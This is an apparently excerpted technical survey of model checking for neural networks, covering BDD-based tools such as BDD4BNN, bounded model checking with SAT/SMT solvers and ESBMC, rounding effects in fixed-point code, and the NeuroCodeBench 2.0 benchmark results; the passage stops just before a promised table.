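For their experiments, Sälzer and colleagues replaced infinite words with finite ones, which restricts the numbers to integers but allows simpler automata. They generated random networks with one input, one output and one to five hidden layers of two neurons each. All weights and biases were −1 or +1, but the values computed by the network could be other integers. The construction time and the numbers of states and transitions grew exponentially with the number of layers. In five networks with four layers, merging states that behave alike removed between 80% and more than 90% of the states,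 so much of the growth is redundant. The benchmarks measured only the construction of the automata. Sälzer and colleagues call the general method "conceptual rather than practical".

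## Symbolic model checking: handling sets of states at once

An explicit checker has to run the network at least once for every allowed input. Symbolic model checking avoids this by working with formulas that describe sets of inputs or states. The formula x₁ = + describes four of the eight inputs of the example network. In a network with 100 binary inputs, the same formula would describe 2⁹⁹ inputs. The method is called "symbolic" because it uses formulas. It is also called "implicit", as in *Model checking deep neural networks*, because a formula determines which states belong to a set without listing them.

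### Sets as decision diagrams

If + is written as 1 and − as 0, a set of states corresponds to a Boolean function that returns 1 for states in the set and 0 for all others. The union of two sets becomes "or", their intersection "and", and the complement of a set "not". A truth table for such a function would have one row per state, so it saves nothing over an explicit list. Symbolic checkers need a more compact form, traditionally the binary decision diagram.

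A BDD is a graph with one starting node, the root. Each decision node tests one variable and has two outgoing edges, one for the value 1 and one for 0. To evaluate the function, one starts at the root and follows the edges until reaching a leaf, which gives the answer 0 or 1. The variables appear in the same order on every path, and two rules keep the graph small:

- If both edges of a node lead to the same place, delete the node, because its test makes no difference.
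- If two nodes test the same variable and have the same successors, merge them.

Reduced BDDs are canonical, meaning that each function has exactly one for a fixed variable order (Bryant, cited in *BDD4BNN* by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021). Two sets are therefore equal exactly when their reduced BDDs are identical, and a set is empty exactly when its reduced BDD is the single leaf 0.

In the example network, the hidden neuron h₁ outputs + when at least two of its three inputs are +. Its BDD has four decision nodes. The root tests x₁, and its two edges lead to different x₂ nodes. If x₁ and x₂ agree, the output is their shared value. If they differ, both paths lead to the same x₃ node, and the output is the value of x₃. The BDDs for h₂ and h₃ have the same shape, but the edges are swapped at the x₃ node for h₂ and at both x₂ nodes for h₃.

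The output y is the majority of h₁, h₂ and h₃. Substituting their BDDs into this majority and applying the two rules leaves a single decision node, x₁, because y always equals x₁. When x₁ is +, each hidden neuron outputs − for only one combination of x₂ and x₃, and the three combinations are different, so at most one hidden neuron is − and the majority is +. When x₁ is −, the same argument holds with the signs reversed.

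This small BDD answers all three questions about the network:

1. The inputs within one flip of (+,+,+) are those with at least two +, so their BDD is the same as that of h₁. Its intersection with "y = −" contains one path to the leaf 1, which is the counterexample (−,+,+).
2. If only x₂ and x₃ may change, the allowed inputs are those with x₁ = +. Their intersection with "y = −" is empty, so the decision is robust.
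3. The BDD for y never tests x₂ or x₃, so any two inputs that agree on x₁ get the same output.

The collapse to one node is specific to this example. In general, combining two BDDs with "and" can produce as many nodes as the product of their sizes, so the BDD for a layer can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

The size of a BDD also depends on the order of its variables. Suppose a checker has to express that two vectors x and x′, each with 20 binary entries, are equal. If each xᵢ comes directly before x′ᵢ, the BDD has 60 decision nodes. If all entries of x come before all entries of x′, the BDD needs a separate branch for every value of x and has 3,145,725 decision nodes. Finding the best order is NP-hard, so tools rely on simple rules, such as taking the pixels of an image row by row.

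### Computing successors until nothing new appears

In a closed loop, the checker also has to find the states that can follow a given set. Let x be the current state and x′ the next one. The transition relation T(x, x′) is a Boolean function that returns 1 if the system can step from x to x′. In the example loop, where y equals x₁, it is

T = (x₁′ ↔ x₁) ∧ (x₂′ ↔ x₁) ∧ (x₃′ ↔ x₂)

The successors of a set S are

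Post(S) = ∃x. S(x) ∧ T(x, x′)

This calculation is called image computation. The "and" keeps the steps that start in S, and the quantifier then removes the old state. To remove one variable from a function, the checker takes the "or" of two versions of the function, one with the variable set to 0 and one with it set to 1. Finally, the checker renames x′ to x.

To find every reachable state, the checker begins with the set R₀ of initial states and repeatedly adds the successors, so that Rᵢ₊₁ = Rᵢ ∪ Post(Rᵢ). It stops when the set no longer changes. Such a set is a fixpoint. The process must end because the sets only grow and the number of states is finite, and canonical BDDs make it easy to see when two successive sets are equal. If the example loop starts at (−,+,+), the sets are:

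| Set | Formula | States |
|---|---|---|
| R₀ | ¬x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃ | 1 |
| R₁ | ¬x₁ ∧ x₃ | 2 |
| R₂ | ¬x₁ ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ x₃) | 3 |
| R₃ | the same as R₂ | 3 |

R₂ is the first set that contains a bad state (one with ¬x₃), so the violation takes two steps, as the explicit search also found. To produce a counterexample, the checker picks a bad state in R₂, looks for a predecessor in R₁, and then looks for that state's predecessor in R₀. R₁ contains more states than R₀ but has a shorter formula, so large sets need not be a problem.

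The checker can also work backwards from the bad states. States with x₂ = − lead to a bad state in one step, and states with x₁ = − do so in at most two. The fixpoint is ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃, which contains every state except (+,+,+). This single calculation covers all eight starting states and shows that the loop is safe only if it starts at (+,+,+).

A calculation with small formulas can still take many steps. For an n-bit counter that starts at zero, each step adds one new state to the reached set, so the checker needs 2ⁿ − 1 steps to reach all 2ⁿ states, even though each intermediate set has a small BDD.

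### BDD4BNN: from neurons to decision diagrams

This procedure is simpler for a feed-forward network. The layers replace time steps, and because their number is fixed, the checker can stop at the last layer without looking for a fixpoint. Zhang and colleagues built BDD4BNN, a tool for binarised networks, on this idea.

They divide a network into blocks. Each internal block multiplies its inputs by weights of −1 or +1, applies batch normalisation, which rescales the sums, and takes the sign. The output block computes a score for each class and picks the largest. The rescaling involves real numbers, but they can be eliminated by counting. Say that an input agrees with its weight if both have the same sign. If a of a neuron's n inputs agree, the weighted sum is a − (n − a) = 2a − n. Let b be the bias, μ and σ the mean and standard deviation used in the normalisation, and α and γ its scale and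 shift. For positive α, the neuron outputs + exactly when

a ≥ ⌈½(n + μ − b − γσ/α)⌉

A condition of the form "at least k of these n statements are true" is a cardinality constraint. In the example network, h₂ has no bias or normalisation, so its threshold is ⌈3/2⌉ = 2, and at least two of x₁ = +, x₂ = + and x₃ = − must hold. If α is negative, enough inputs must disagree instead. Comparing two class scores also reduces to a cardinality constraint, since inputs with the same weight for both classes cancel out.

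Cardinality constraints have small BDDs. At any point in the evaluation, only the numbers of true and false statements so far matter, so k(n − k + 1) decision nodes are enough. Zhang and colleagues give the size as O((n − k)·k). A neuron with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50 needs 2,550 nodes, whereas its truth table would have 2¹⁰⁰ rows. The variable order does not affect the size of a single neuron's BDD, but the BDDs grow when neurons are combined.

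Another cardinality constraint defines the set of allowed inputs. If up to r of n pixels may flip, at least n − r must keep their original value. For a 28 by 28 image with up to four flips, a BDD with 3,900 decision nodes represents all 15.7 billion allowed images.

BDD4BNN then proceeds as follows:

1. Build the BDD for the allowed inputs.
2. For the next block, build a BDD for each neuron, restrict it to the vectors that can actually arrive at this block, and combine the neurons with "and".
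3. Join the result to the BDD for the earlier blocks and remove the variables in between.
4. Compute which vectors can leave the block, and use them as the allowed inputs of the following one.
5. After the last internal block, build one BDD per class, which contains exactly the allowed inputs that the network assigns to that class.

The restriction in step 2 is essential. A follow-up study, *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), switched it off for two networks with 100 inputs. Every run then exceeded eight hours or 256 GB of memory, even with only two flips. With the restriction, the same checks took at most about two seconds.

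### How large a network can be

For the 2021 experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained 12 networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after shrinking most of the images and turning the pixels black or white. The networks had between 9 and 784 inputs and up to 200 hidden neurons. Each check ran on one processor core with an eight-hour limit.

With unrestricted inputs, the tool took about three hours and used 153 million nodes on a network with 36 inputs and 25 hidden neurons, and it timed out on one with 64 inputs and 10 hidden neurons. The first network has 2³⁶ (about 69 billion) possible inputs. An explicit checker would need to run it 6.3 million times a second to finish in three hours, which is probably achievable for a binarised network of this size.

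The tool did much better on small regions around an image. The following times are averages over ten images, one per digit.

| Inputs | Hidden layers | Up to 2 flips | Up to 4 flips | Up to 6 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.65 s | 653 s | out of memory |
| 100 | 50, 20 | 0.14 s | 45 s | 12,491 s, one timeout |
| 100 | 100, 50 | 1.99 s | 1,429 s | out of memory |
| 784 | 30, 50, 50, 50 | 5.52 s | 6.60 s | 238 s |
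| 784 | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 12.4 s | 16.9 s | 11,058 s, one timeout |

On the eight larger networks, all checks with up to four flips succeeded, as did 75 of 80 with five flips and 48 of 80 with six.

At four flips, the networks with 784 inputs were easier than those with 100, although their regions contain thousands of times more images. Zhang and colleagues conclude that running time probably depends mainly on the number of neurons per layer. BDDs therefore complement enumeration, whose running time depends mostly on the number of allowed inputs.

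BDDs are not always faster than enumeration. Flipping up to four of 100 pixels gives only 4.1 million images, and a processor can handle 64 binary weights in one operation. Running the network with a single hidden layer of 100 neurons on every image should take seconds, whereas BDD4BNN took 11 minutes. With 784 pixels and up to four flips, BDD4BNN covered 15.7 billion images in 6.6 seconds, far faster than enumeration on one core could. BDDs are therefore most useful for narrow networks with large input regions.

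In the closest earlier work, Shih, Darwiche and Choi (2019) also produced a BDD for a binarised network, but they used a learning algorithm that treats the network largely as a black box. The algorithm builds a candidate BDD, checks with a SAT solver whether it matches the network throughout the region, and uses any mismatch to improve the candidate. Learning a BDD with n nodes takes n of these checks and more than 6n² runs of the network on single inputs.

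In 2023 Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on the network that Shih and colleagues had used. It distinguishes the digits 0 and 8 and has 64 inputs and five hidden neurons. For an image of a smiling face with up to five flips, the learning method took 25,645 seconds and the direct construction took 0.09 seconds. With six flips, the learning method timed out, while the direct construction took 0.25 seconds. The BDDs for five flips were similar in size (12,297 and 13,127 nodes), so the speedup came from how they were built.

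The 2023 version of the tool, BNNQuanalyst, can also divide the work among processor cores. With 39 parallel workers, the time to check the network with 36 inputs fell from three hours to less than two minutes. For regions with up to five flips, the parallel version completed 95 of 120 cases, compared with 69 for the sequential version. But parallel work gives only a constant-factor speedup, which exponential growth soon outweighs, and the network with 64 inputs still timed out when all inputs were allowed.

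### Counting the violations

A BDD represents all adversarial examples, so the checker can count them exactly, whereas a solver that looks for one example can stop when it finds it. The checker works upwards from the leaves. Leaf 0 has the value 0, leaf 1 has the value 1, and each decision node gets the average of its two successors' values. The value at the root is the proportion of all inputs for which the function returns 1.

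For the first question about the example network, the BDD for the violations has three decision nodes in a row. Their values from the bottom up are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, so one of the eight possible inputs is a violation. Since the allowed region contains four inputs, a quarter of it violates the property. The calculation visits each node once, so it takes time proportional to the size of the BDD, even if there are billions of violations.

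Zhang and colleagues argue that counts are more informative than a yes-or-no answer because adversarial examples almost always exist. The benchmark used in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) supports this. Only 125 of its 960 robustness questions about binarised networks had no adversarial input, so a yes-or-no answer would be "not robust" for the other 87%.

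For each of eight digits, the network with 784 inputs and 180 hidden neurons correctly classified all 15.7 billion images with up to four flipped pixels. It misclassified the image of a 5 before any pixel was flipped. For the image of a 1, counting showed that it misclassified 2,762,267,796 images, or 17.6%, all of them as a 2. The network is therefore not robust around the 1, but it mistakes none of these images for a 7, for example. Zhang and colleagues call this absence of a particular error targeted robustness, which matters when some errors are more dangerous than others.

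They also used the tool to find the largest number of flips the network can withstand on a given image. The tool adds or removes one flip at a time and reuses existing BDDs. For the same eight digits, the network withstood at least six flips, which covers a region of about 320 trillion images. The proof took about 30 seconds for the easiest digit and more than three hours for the hardest.

BDDs can also explain decisions. A prime implicant is a minimal set of input values that guarantees a particular class whatever the other inputs are, and an essential feature is a value shared by every input in that class. In the example network, x₁ = + is both a prime implicant and an essential feature of the output +. In larger networks the two usually differ, because a prime implicant is sufficient for the class while an essential feature is necessary.

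The main alternative to an exact count is an estimate from a SAT-based counter. Zhang and colleagues compared BDD4BNN with one that guarantees an estimate within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with 80% confidence. BDD4BNN solved all 120 cases and was between 5 and 1,340 times faster on the 115 that the other tool completed. Of those 115 estimates, 89 (77%) were within the guaranteed range, and chance could explain the shortfall from 80%.

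However, the two tools may have counted different things for images that the network already misclassifies, which weakens the comparison of their accuracy. The 2021 paper counted departures from an image's true class, whereas the SAT-based tool counts departures from the class the network predicts. In 2023 Zhang and colleagues adopted the definition based on the predicted class.

SAT-based counting has since improved. Yang and colleagues built a counter that handles neurons directly and issues a certificate that a separate program can check. With the same factor of 1.8 and 80% confidence, it produced certified estimates for 827 of the 960 questions. The exact counter Ganak, which also works from a Boolean formula, solved 424. The comparison did not include a BDD-based tool, so it does not show whether BDDs or SAT-based counting work better. In general, a BDD takes longer to build than a Boolean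 formula, but queries such as counting solutions are then faster.

Other recent work on binarised networks also avoids BDDs. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) uses integer programming. *Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (Singh, Saeedi and Zhang, 2026) turns robustness into an optimisation problem for physics-inspired solvers, and tests this approach on black-and-white MNIST images with methods such as simulated annealing. Such a solver can find an adversarial example, but failing to find one doesn't prove robustness, whereas an empty BDD does.

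### FANNet+: the same network with symbolic noise

FANNet+ represents sets of states as formulas with arithmetic instead of BDDs. Naseer and colleagues ran both FANNet+ and FANNet on the same networks, so the two tools are useful to compare.

FANNet+ treats the noise as a variable that can take any value in the allowed range. The model of the heart-disease network therefore needs three states instead of up to 388,963: an initial state, one for "correctly classified" and one for "misclassified". The property to check is that the classification is correct whenever the noise is within that range.

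Naseer and colleagues justify the smaller model by merging states with the same label. Merging can be unsafe in other transition systems, because two states with the same label can have different futures, but in this model the futures do not matter.

For noise of up to 10%, the running time for the heart-disease network fell from about 87,800 seconds to about 15, a factor of nearly 6,000. The largest speedup in the study was about 8,000-fold. Both tools reported the same noise tolerances. FANNet+ also collected more counterexamples within the same five-minute limit because it ran faster.

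Both tools run on nuXmv, so these figures show how much the way a model is written can affect the same checker's performance. They do not measure the advantage of symbolic over explicit search. Simply enumerating the noise patterns would still be faster than using either tool.

Naseer and colleagues also report that FANNet+ handles networks with about 80 times more parameters than FANNet could. These larger networks are those of ACAS Xu, and for them the tool no longer covers every input. It divides each input's range into segments, lets some inputs vary freely, and fixes the others at one random value per segment. The checker then searches each resulting slice. Any violation it finds is real, but it can miss violations between the slices, so it never proves a safety property of an ACAS Xu network.

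Of the 45 networks, the dedicated verifier Marabou proved property φ₁ for 28 within two hours each, while FANNet+ timed out on all 45. FANNet+ did better at finding violations. Reluplex, an older dedicated verifier, found violations of φ₂ in 40 networks, and FANNet+ found them in 34 of these. For φ₄, FANNet+ finished searching 31 networks and found no violations, but only Marabou and Reluplex could conclude that the property holds.

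On the network labelled 2_2, Reluplex and Marabou reported that φ₄ holds, but FANNet+ returned a counterexample, which Naseer and colleagues say they confirmed through Marabou's Python interface. The property concerns an intruder straight ahead that is moving away more slowly than the aircraft. In the counterexample, the angle to the intruder is 3. If the unit is radians, as in the networks' inputs, the intruder is almost directly behind the aircraft and the property does not apply. An angle of 3 degrees would fit the property, but then both Reluplex and Marabou would have been wrong. Running the network once on this input, with the units stated and the input limits checked, would resolve the disagreement. Until then, it is weak evidence of an error in Reluplex and Marabou.

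## Bounded model checking of a single pass through the network

To find out whether a network is robust, a user needs only one adversarial input or a proof that there are none, not a BDD of every such input. Bounded model checking encodes all runs of up to k steps as a single formula and passes it to a solver, which looks for one violation.

### The formula and how a solver decides it

For a transition system with initial states I and step relation T, the formula is

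I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (bad(s₀) ∨ bad(s₁) ∨ … ∨ bad(sₖ))

The first part of the formula is true when s₀ is an initial state. The k copies of T are true when each state follows from the one before, and the last part is true when at least one state is bad. If some choice of s₀, …, sₖ makes the whole formula true, the formula is satisfiable and that choice is a counterexample.

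For the example loop started at (−,+,+), the formula with k = 1 is unsatisfiable because the first two states are good. With k = 2 it is satisfiable, and the solver returns the same run as the explicit search. An unsatisfiable formula therefore rules out violations only within the first k steps.

A SAT solver usually receives the formula as a list of clauses. A clause joins several literals with "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. Every clause has to be true. The solver proceeds roughly as follows:

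1. If all literals of a clause but one are false, make the remaining one true. Repeat this as long as possible.
2. If no clause forces a value, guess the value of some variable and go back to step 1.
3. If a clause becomes false, work out which guesses led to this, add a new clause that rules out their combination, and take back the latest of them.
4. Stop when every variable has a value (satisfiable) or when a contradiction arises without any guesses (unsatisfiable).

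The clauses added in step 3 make the solver much faster than trial and error, because each can exclude an enormous number of assignments.

An SMT solver also accepts arithmetic. It can combine the search with a separate procedure for linear inequalities over the real numbers, or it can treat each number as a row of bits (a bit-vector) and translate additions and multiplications into clauses, much as a chip implements them with logic gates. The real-number encoding is usually faster to solve, but the bit-vector encoding reproduces what a computer calculates.

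### The example network as clauses

The example network needs no arithmetic. Let each variable stand for the statement that the corresponding value is +. The neuron h₁ outputs + when at least two of its inputs are +, which takes six clauses:

(¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ h₁), (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ h₁), (¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ h₁)

(x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬h₁), (x₁ ∨ x₃ ∨ ¬h₁), (x₂ ∨ x₃ ∨ ¬h₁)

The clauses for h₂ are the same with x₃ negated, and those for h₃ are the same with x₂ negated. The output y takes six more clauses over h₁, h₂ and h₃. The whole network therefore has seven variables and 24 clauses.

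The second question, where only x₂ and x₃ may change, is the easiest to begin with. It adds the clauses x₁ (the first input stays +) and ¬y (the output is −). No clause forces anything else, so the solver guesses that x₂ is true. Then h₁ and h₂ must be true, and two positive hidden neurons make y true, which contradicts ¬y. So x₂ is false, and h₃ must be true. Because y is false, h₁ and h₂ must then both be false. But a false h₁ forces x₃ to be false, and a false h₂ forces x₃ to be true, so the formula is unsatisfiable and the decision is therefore robust. The solver made one guess and did not have to try values for x₃, whereas the explicit checker ran the network on all four inputs.

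In the first question, any one input may flip. The clauses (x₁ ∨ x₂), (x₁ ∨ x₃) and (x₂ ∨ x₃) require at least two inputs to be +. If the solver tries setting x₁ to true, it reaches the same contradictions and learns the clause ¬x₁. The clauses (x₁ ∨ x₂) and (x₁ ∨ x₃) then force x₂ and x₃ to be true, which makes h₁ true and h₂, h₃ and y false. Every clause holds, so the formula is satisfiable, and (−,+,+) is the counterexample.

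Checking consistency requires a second copy of the network. If the copies share x₁, the formula has 13 variables and 48 clauses, plus the unit clauses y for one copy and ¬y′ for the other. A true x₁ contradicts ¬y′ by the argument above, and a false x₁ contradicts y by the same argument with the signs reversed. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable, so the network is consistent.

Larger neurons need a more compact encoding, because listing all the combinations, as above, would take about 2 × 10²⁹ clauses for a neuron with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50. The usual solution is to add variables that record a running count. For example, one can translate each of the 2,550 decision nodes in this neuron's BDD into a few clauses. The formula for a whole network consists of the clauses for its neurons, so it grows in proportion to the network. Any exponential growth is therefore in the solver's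 running time rather than, as with BDDs, in the size of the representation.

Each ReLU neuron has two cases, active and inactive. The solver often rules out many combinations at once instead of trying each one.

### Why a bounded search gives a complete proof

No finite k was enough to prove the example loop safe, because the loop never ends. A feed-forward network finishes after a fixed number of steps. If each layer counts as one step, the example network has three states: the inputs, the hidden values and the output. With k = 2 the formula covers the entire run, so finding no violation within two steps proves that there is none at all.

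If the network is a program, the steps are program instructions, and the loops that add up products have to run a fixed number of times. A model checker can find out by itself whether it has unrolled them completely. Sena, Alves and colleagues (2020), in *Incremental Verification of Fixed-Point Implementations of Neural Networks*, give the test as a second formula, which in simplified notation is

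I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬done(sₖ)

The second formula is satisfiable if some run is still going after k steps. If both this formula and the violation formula are unsatisfiable, the program is safe. If only the violation formula is unsatisfiable, the tool increases k and tries again. For the example loop, the second formula would be satisfiable for every k.

Raising k one step at a time mostly wastes time for a feed-forward network, though it is useful when nobody knows how long a program runs. The program checks the output property after the last loop, and no run gets that far until k covers the longest loop. If that loop sums over 25 inputs, checks with k below 25 cannot find a violation, and a single check with k = 25 is enough.

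### The network as a C program

The first question about the example network looks like this in C:

```c
int sign(int t) { return t > 0 ? 1 : -1; }

int main() {
  int x1 = nondet_int(), x2 = nondet_int(), x3 = nondet_int();
  assume(x1 == 1 || x1 == -1);
  assume(x2 == 1 || x2 == -1);
  assume(x3 == 1 || x3 == -1);
  assume(x1 + x2 + x3 >= 1);     // at most one flip from (+,+,+)
  int h1 = sign(x1 + x2 + x3);
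  int h2 = sign(x1 + x2 - x3);
  int h3 = sign(x1 - x2 + x3);
  int y  = sign(h1 + h2 + h3);
  assert(y == 1);
}
```

The function `nondet_int()` returns an arbitrary integer. Each `assume` discards the runs in which its condition is false, and the `assert` states the property. For the second question, `assume(x1 == 1)` replaces the last assumption.

The model checker unrolls all loops and renames the variables so that each is assigned only once. Every assignment then becomes an equation. The formula for the solver consists of these equations, the assumptions and the negated assertion.

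If a mistake in the assumptions leaves no input that satisfies them, any assertion holds and the result is worthless. According to Manino and colleagues, two spacecraft-landing files in an early version of NeuroCodeBench had lost the exponents of some constants, which left no allowed inputs. One of these files was labelled "unsafe", although no program could have violated its property.

### How rounding changes the answer

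Sena and colleagues illustrate the effect of rounding with the small network

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂)

and the requirement that f be at least 2.7 at the input (0.749, 0.498). Over the real numbers the output is 2.745, so the requirement holds. In a fixed-point format with six binary digits after the point, every number is a multiple of 1/64. Rounding down turns the inputs into 47/64 and 31/64. The two ReLUs then output 1/64 and 171/64, and their sum is 172/64, or about 2.69, which is too small. Rounding to the nearest multiple would give the inputs 48/64 and 32/64 and the output 2.75, which is large enough. The verdict depends on the rounding rule as well as on the number of digits.

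The gaps between floating-point numbers grow with their size, which is why SoftSign, x / (|x| + 1), can decrease as x increases in 32-bit arithmetic. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about one millionth apart between 8 and 16, and about two millionths apart between 16 and 32. For x = 15, the denominator is exactly 16 and the result is 0.9375. The second input in the counterexample, about 15.000003, is three of the smaller gaps above 15. Adding 1 gives a number exactly halfway between two of the more widely spaced ones, and the standard rule for ties rounds it up. This makes the denominator slightly too large, so the result is 0.93749994.

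The exact function rises between these two inputs, but only by about 10⁻⁸, which is less than the gap between neighbouring results.

Like consistency, the assertion compares two runs, so its inputs together have 64 bits and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations. That is too many to enumerate, but the formula contains only two additions and two divisions besides the comparisons. Random testing could easily miss a violation, because the calculation above shows that one can depend on a single tie.

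### ESBMC on network code

Researchers in Manchester and Brazil have applied ESBMC, a bounded model checker for C programs, to neural networks since 2019. The first of these studies, *Incremental Bounded Model Checking of Artificial Neural Networks in CUDA* (Sena, Bessa and colleagues, 2019), checked networks written in CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming graphics processors. These programs call functions from Nvidia's libraries for operations such as matrix multiplication. Sena and colleagues wrote simplified versions of these functions and compared their outputs with the originals. The results therefore rely on the simplified versions also behaving like the originals on every input they did not test.

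Sena and colleagues checked a three-layer network that recognised vowels in images of 5 by 5 pixels. They used ESBMC to search for an image within a given Euclidean distance of a clean letter that the network would misclassify. The 14 checks took between 1 and 63 hours, averaging about 19. They attribute the long run times to the bit-vector encoding, and note that a tool using real arithmetic had found adversarial images for networks with 12 layers in at most 20 minutes.

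Two of the checks were uninformative because any network that recognises both A and O must fail them. They allowed images within distances of 2.5 and 3.5 of the O, and the clean images of the two letters are 2.449 apart, so the clean A was itself among the allowed images.

In 2020 Sena and colleagues repeated the experiment with fixed-point numbers that had 32 bits before and 32 bits after the point. ESBMC found adversarial images in 18 of 21 cases and ran out of time in the other three. The average time was about 47 hours, and the slowest completed check took more than five days.

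The experiments also tested interval analysis, which computes a lower and an upper bound for each variable before the solver starts. It made almost no difference in the search for adversarial images. In a different task, where the inputs were known, it reduced the time to measure how many neurons a fixed set of images activates in certain ways from about 1,280 to 820 seconds in one case.

### Making the formulas easier to solve

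Checking was much faster in the next study, *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (Sena, Song and colleagues, 2021), where ESBMC completed most checks in minutes. The two networks were still small. One classified irises by species from the size of their petals and sepals, and had 4 inputs, 7 hidden neurons and 3 outputs. The other recognised vowels, and had 25 inputs, hidden layers of 10 and 4 neurons, and 5 outputs.

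Part of the improvement probably came from limiting the change in each input separately, instead of limiting the Euclidean distance as the earlier checks had. Each separate limit is a pair of linear inequalities, which are easier for the solver than the squared unknowns in a Euclidean distance.

The rest came from reducing the formula before passing it to the solver. Interval analysis is the easiest way of doing this to follow by hand. Sena and colleagues give an example with two inputs x and y, each 0 or 1, and three neurons that apply ReLU to 2x − 3y, x + 4y and 3x + y. The first sum lies between −3 and 2, the second between 0 and 5, and the third between 0 and 4. The second and third can never be negative, so their ReLUs change nothing and the tool can delete them, which leaves one case distinction instead of three.

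Sena and colleagues switched the methods on and off one at a time to find out which ones matter. They ran 156 checks of the two networks, using 8-, 16- and 32-bit fixed-point numbers.

| Method | What it does | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Simplifying expressions | shortens formulas and regroups long sums | without it, every check ran out of memory at 128 GB |
| Intervals from the tool Frama-C | adds bounds for intermediate values as assumptions | up to about 100 times faster if the property holds, no gain if it fails |
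| ESBMC's own interval analysis | does the same, but only for integer variables | almost none |
| Slicing | removes code that cannot affect the assertion | a small gain, mainly in short checks |
| Constant propagation | calculates in advance whatever does not depend on the inputs | none |
| Incremental solving | keeps facts from one solver call to the next | no gain |

Slicing helps less than it does in ordinary software because nearly every neuron affects the output. Constant propagation does not help here, because all inputs may vary, but Sena and colleagues expect it to help when an attacker can change only a few of them.

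The choice of solver mattered as much as the intervals. Yices was up to about 100 times faster than Boolector, and Z3 failed to finish most of the checks.

Regrouping sums was indispensable here, but in floating-point arithmetic the order of the additions can change the result, so a tool that regroups them may check a slightly different program from the one that will run. This problem does not arise in fixed-point arithmetic that wraps around on overflow, where the result is the same in any order.

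Song, Manino and colleagues (2021), in *QNNVerifier*, released these methods as an open-source tool.

### Replacing curves with tables

The iris and vowel networks use the sigmoid function and the hyperbolic tangent, both of which contain exponentials. Solvers handle exponentials badly, so Sena and colleagues replaced each function with a table of its values. They prove how large the table must be. If the function changes by at most λ times the change in its input, then over an interval of length L the error stays below ε with

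N ≥ 1 + Lλ/ε

evenly spaced entries. The sigmoid has λ = 1/4. From −20 to 20, with a permitted error of 0.01, it needs 1 + 40 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 1,001 entries.

This bound applies to a single neuron, and later layers can amplify the error. In the experiments, refining the tables from one to two decimal places changed one of the 156 verdicts, from "unsafe" to "safe". With three decimal places, ESBMC timed out on 66 checks, including all 62 for which it had previously found a counterexample. Sena and colleagues chose two decimal places and confirmed the counterexamples by running the networks with the exact functions.

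A confirmed counterexample is real regardless of the tables, but a "safe" verdict covers only the network with the tables. As with Jia and Rinard's rounding layer, the proof applies to the device if it uses the same tables.

### How many bits a network needs

Sena and colleagues also checked the same properties at every word length up to 32 bits. The iris network needs 6 bits for the sign and the integer part. All 27 of its robustness properties held with 6 bits, 19 held with 7, and 24 held at every length from 12 to 31.

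The perfect robustness score at 6 bits doesn't show that 6 bits is a good choice. That precision leaves no bits for fractions, so the network computes with whole numbers, and rounding probably removes most small changes to the inputs. A network that always gives the same answer is also perfectly robust, so robustness results for low-precision networks mean little without the accuracy of the same networks.

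Sena and colleagues' largest test used property φ₁ of the ACAS Xu networks. ESBMC and the dedicated verifier Neurify both proved it for all 45 networks, while Marabou, another dedicated verifier, timed out on 13. When Neurify was limited to one thread, ESBMC was faster on 24 of the networks.

This comparison is less impressive than it looks because of the number format. ESBMC checked 32-bit versions of the networks with 28 bits for the sign and integer part, which Sena and colleagues say they needed to avoid overflow. The other four bits hold the fraction, so every weight is a multiple of 1/16, and the rounded networks may behave quite differently from the originals. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1, as Sena and colleagues describe for their method in general, each of the five inputs has only 17 possible values. Enumeration could then cover all of the about 1.4 million combinations in a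 second or two at the speed that Jia and Rinard measured.

### NeuroCodeBench 2.0

These studies tested one tool on its developers' own examples. NeuroCodeBench 2.0 allows a broader comparison, with 912 C programs that range from single mathematical functions to complete networks. It labels 450 programs safe and 462 unsafe, and Manino and colleagues are certain of most of these labels. For functions with a single 32-bit input, they got the reference answer by explicitly enumerating all of the roughly four billion values. They built many of the other programs to have a known answer. The labels of the safe networks taken from a competition for dedicated verifiers are the least certain, because they rest on proofs in real arithmetic.

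Manino and colleagues gave each of eight tools 900 seconds of processor time and 15 GB of memory per program. They ran every tool unchanged, in the version its developers had submitted to the 2024 software verification competition. This includes ESBMC, which all of the researchers have worked on.

| Tool | Correct | Incorrect | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
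| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

CBMC, another bounded model checker for C, solved more than twice as many programs as ESBMC, but about a quarter of its verdicts were wrong. All 121 errors were false alarms, in which CBMC reported a violation that does not exist. A false alarm is relatively harmless if it comes with a counterexample, because the user can check it by running the program on the reported input. Manino and colleagues did this with some of CBMC's counterexamples and found no violation. PeSCo's ten errors are more dangerous because it declared unsafe programs safe, and a user has no comparably simple way to discover that.

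Many of CBMC's false alarms arise because the C standard does not specify how accurately functions such as the exponential must be computed, and CBMC often lets them return an arbitrary number, sometimes within a plausible range. When Manino and colleagues added source code for these functions from the MUSL library, CBMC's errors fell from 121 to 25, while its correct verdicts fell only from 371 to 354. Pinaka's errors fell from 82 to 5. ESBMC did worse with the extra code, solving 15 fewer programs and giving three wrong verdicts.

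The results also depend strongly on program size. The last column below shows the average share of correct verdicts across all eight tools.

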